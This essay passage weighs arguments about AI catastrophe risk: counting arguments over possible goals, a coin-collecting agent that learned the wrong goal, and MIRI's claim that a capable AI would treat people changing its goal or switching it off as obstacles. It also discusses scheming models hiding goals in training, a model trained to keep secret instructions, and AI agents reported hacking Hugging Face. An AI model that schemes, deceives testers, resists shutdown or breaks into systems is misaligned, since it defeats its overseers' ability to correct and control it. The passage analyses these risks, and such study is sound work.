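Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The trouble is that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on what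 "random" means:

- If we pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.

Goals raise the same problem, because how common concern for people seems depends on what we list. Human welfare is one entry among thousands in a list of things an AI could maximise, but concern for people would appear much more often in a list of the instructions that companies give their AIs.

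Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended a corrected count that gives simpler goals more weight. A simple rule corresponds to more settings of a network's internal numbers than a complicated rule does, which would explain why networks learn addition. The corrected count might still favour harmful goals. Maximising blackness, for example, seems simpler than being helpful, and a clever enough AI with that goal would have a reason to behave well in training.

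Another comment described an AI that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of each level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When researchers put the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to collect it. Countless strange goals would also have fitted the new training games, but the AI didn't learn any of them.

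This AI was too simple to deceive anyone, so the result may not apply to a model that understands it is in training. It may matter whether a model acquires decent goals before the ability to scheme. If it does, it has no reason to scheme, however many other goals it could have had. If it learns to scheme first, its good behaviour in training is little evidence of what its goals are.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that AIs will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. But refuting an argument for expecting schemers does not show that they are so rare. Belrose and Pope add that neural networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) mentions an experiment that weakens this point. In 2024, researchers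 at the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions in training, and it kept them secret during testing. This shows that a model can learn to behave deceptively if researchers train it to, though not that ordinary training would have the same result.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counting provides some evidence, but argues that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers actually train AI. That seems right. The count is a reason for uncertainty, but it can't justify near-certainty in either direction.

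### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares leads it. They helped write *The Problem*, which states their case more briefly than their 2025 book. *The Problem* predicts that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

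They begin by claiming that solving long, difficult problems is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Stockfish, the top chess program, changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. An AI that could complete large projects in the real world would have to be just as persistent. It would then treat people who tried to change its goal or switch it off as further obstacles.

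MIRI also expects the goal to be wrong. Developers "grow" an AI by training it, without designing its inner workings, and they can measure its behaviour more easily than its goals. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who left many descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty foods that now leads humans to eat junk food. MIRI expects training to instil similarly unreliable substitutes for the goals developers intend.

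In his blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of the same name, Aaronson calls orthogonality one of the "crucial underpinnings" of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They need it because if intelligence guaranteed good values, it would not matter much what training instilled. But the high probability they assign to catastrophe comes mostly from their claims about training and the comparison with evolution, and partly from a counting argument. MIRI argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, so our inability to predict its goal should not reassure us. This argument has the weakness Belrose and Pope identified, because it depends on how training selects among the possible goals.

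The comparison with evolution is also limited, because natural selection could not foresee junk food, whereas developers can test an AI in situations they expect it to meet later and then retrain it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are not rooted in evidence. MIRI acknowledges that modern training is much less random than natural selection, but replies that a capable AI may learn to deceive its testers. It also argues that some problems will appear only in systems too dangerous for developers to learn from their mistakes.

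According to Lawfare, the book's case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The orthogonality thesis does not settle any of them.

### Allowing for uncertainty about morality

Someone might accept much of this argument but still think that a superintelligence could discover the moral truth and be compelled to follow it, as the Tall Order claims. A simple calculation shows how much this hope should reduce an estimate of the risk. Let

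- *t* be the probability that a superintelligence would follow the moral truth, whatever goal people gave it,
- *r* be the risk of catastrophe if it would not, and
- *h* be the risk of catastrophe if it would.

The total risk is then

(1 − *t*)*r* + *th*

Suppose *t* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.05. These numbers are invented, and *r* already allows for the chance that developers succeed in giving the AI good goals. The total risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09. A 20% chance that superintelligence would follow the moral truth therefore reduces the risk from 10% to 9%. The table shows the risk for other values of *t*, keeping *r* at 0.1.

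| Probability that a superintelligence follows the moral truth | Total risk if *h* = 0.05 | Total risk if *h* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 1% |

The hope also makes precautions a little less valuable. Halving *r* while leaving *h* unchanged would reduce the total risk by 4 percentage points when *t* is 20%, instead of 5 when *t* is zero. But complacency could have a much larger effect. If developers relied on the 20% chance and became careless, doubling *r* to 0.2, the total would rise to 17%.

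*h* is not zero for two reasons. One is that the moral truth might require something terrible for humans, such as turning everyone into hedonium. Bostrom suggests that designers who were even slightly unsure about hedonistic utilitarianism might gladly spare the Milky Way. A superintelligence compelled to maximise pleasure could not, because sparing even one galaxy would mean less pleasure. If the Tall Order were true, designers couldn't prevent this by choosing different values for the machine.

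This danger would be smaller if it were in fact morally wrong to kill people for the sake of greater benefits. Some philosophers would also deny that the outcome was a catastrophe. As Thorstad notes, humanity's successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Human extinction nevertheless counts as a catastrophe in the calculation, whether or not it would be morally best.

The other reason is that an AI could become dangerous before it became wise. Breaking into computers or designing a virus takes technical skill, and moral truths might be much harder to discover. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not need to be superintelligent to do it.

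These two dangers together could produce a figure close to the one in the example. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an AI causes a catastrophe before it learns the moral truth and, if it doesn't, a 2% chance that the moral truth then leads it to cause one. Then *h* is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 0.05.

The calculation assumes that if the orthogonality thesis is false, it is false because intelligence leads to moral behaviour. But Christiano warned in the Arbital comments that most of the plausible ways it could fail would be bad news. Suppose there is a 10% chance that powerful AIs cannot stably care about human welfare, which would raise the risk of catastrophe to 30%. If there is still a 20% chance that a superintelligence would follow the moral truth, which would lower the risk to 5%, the total risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.11. That 11% is higher than the 10% estimate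 of someone certain that the thesis is true.
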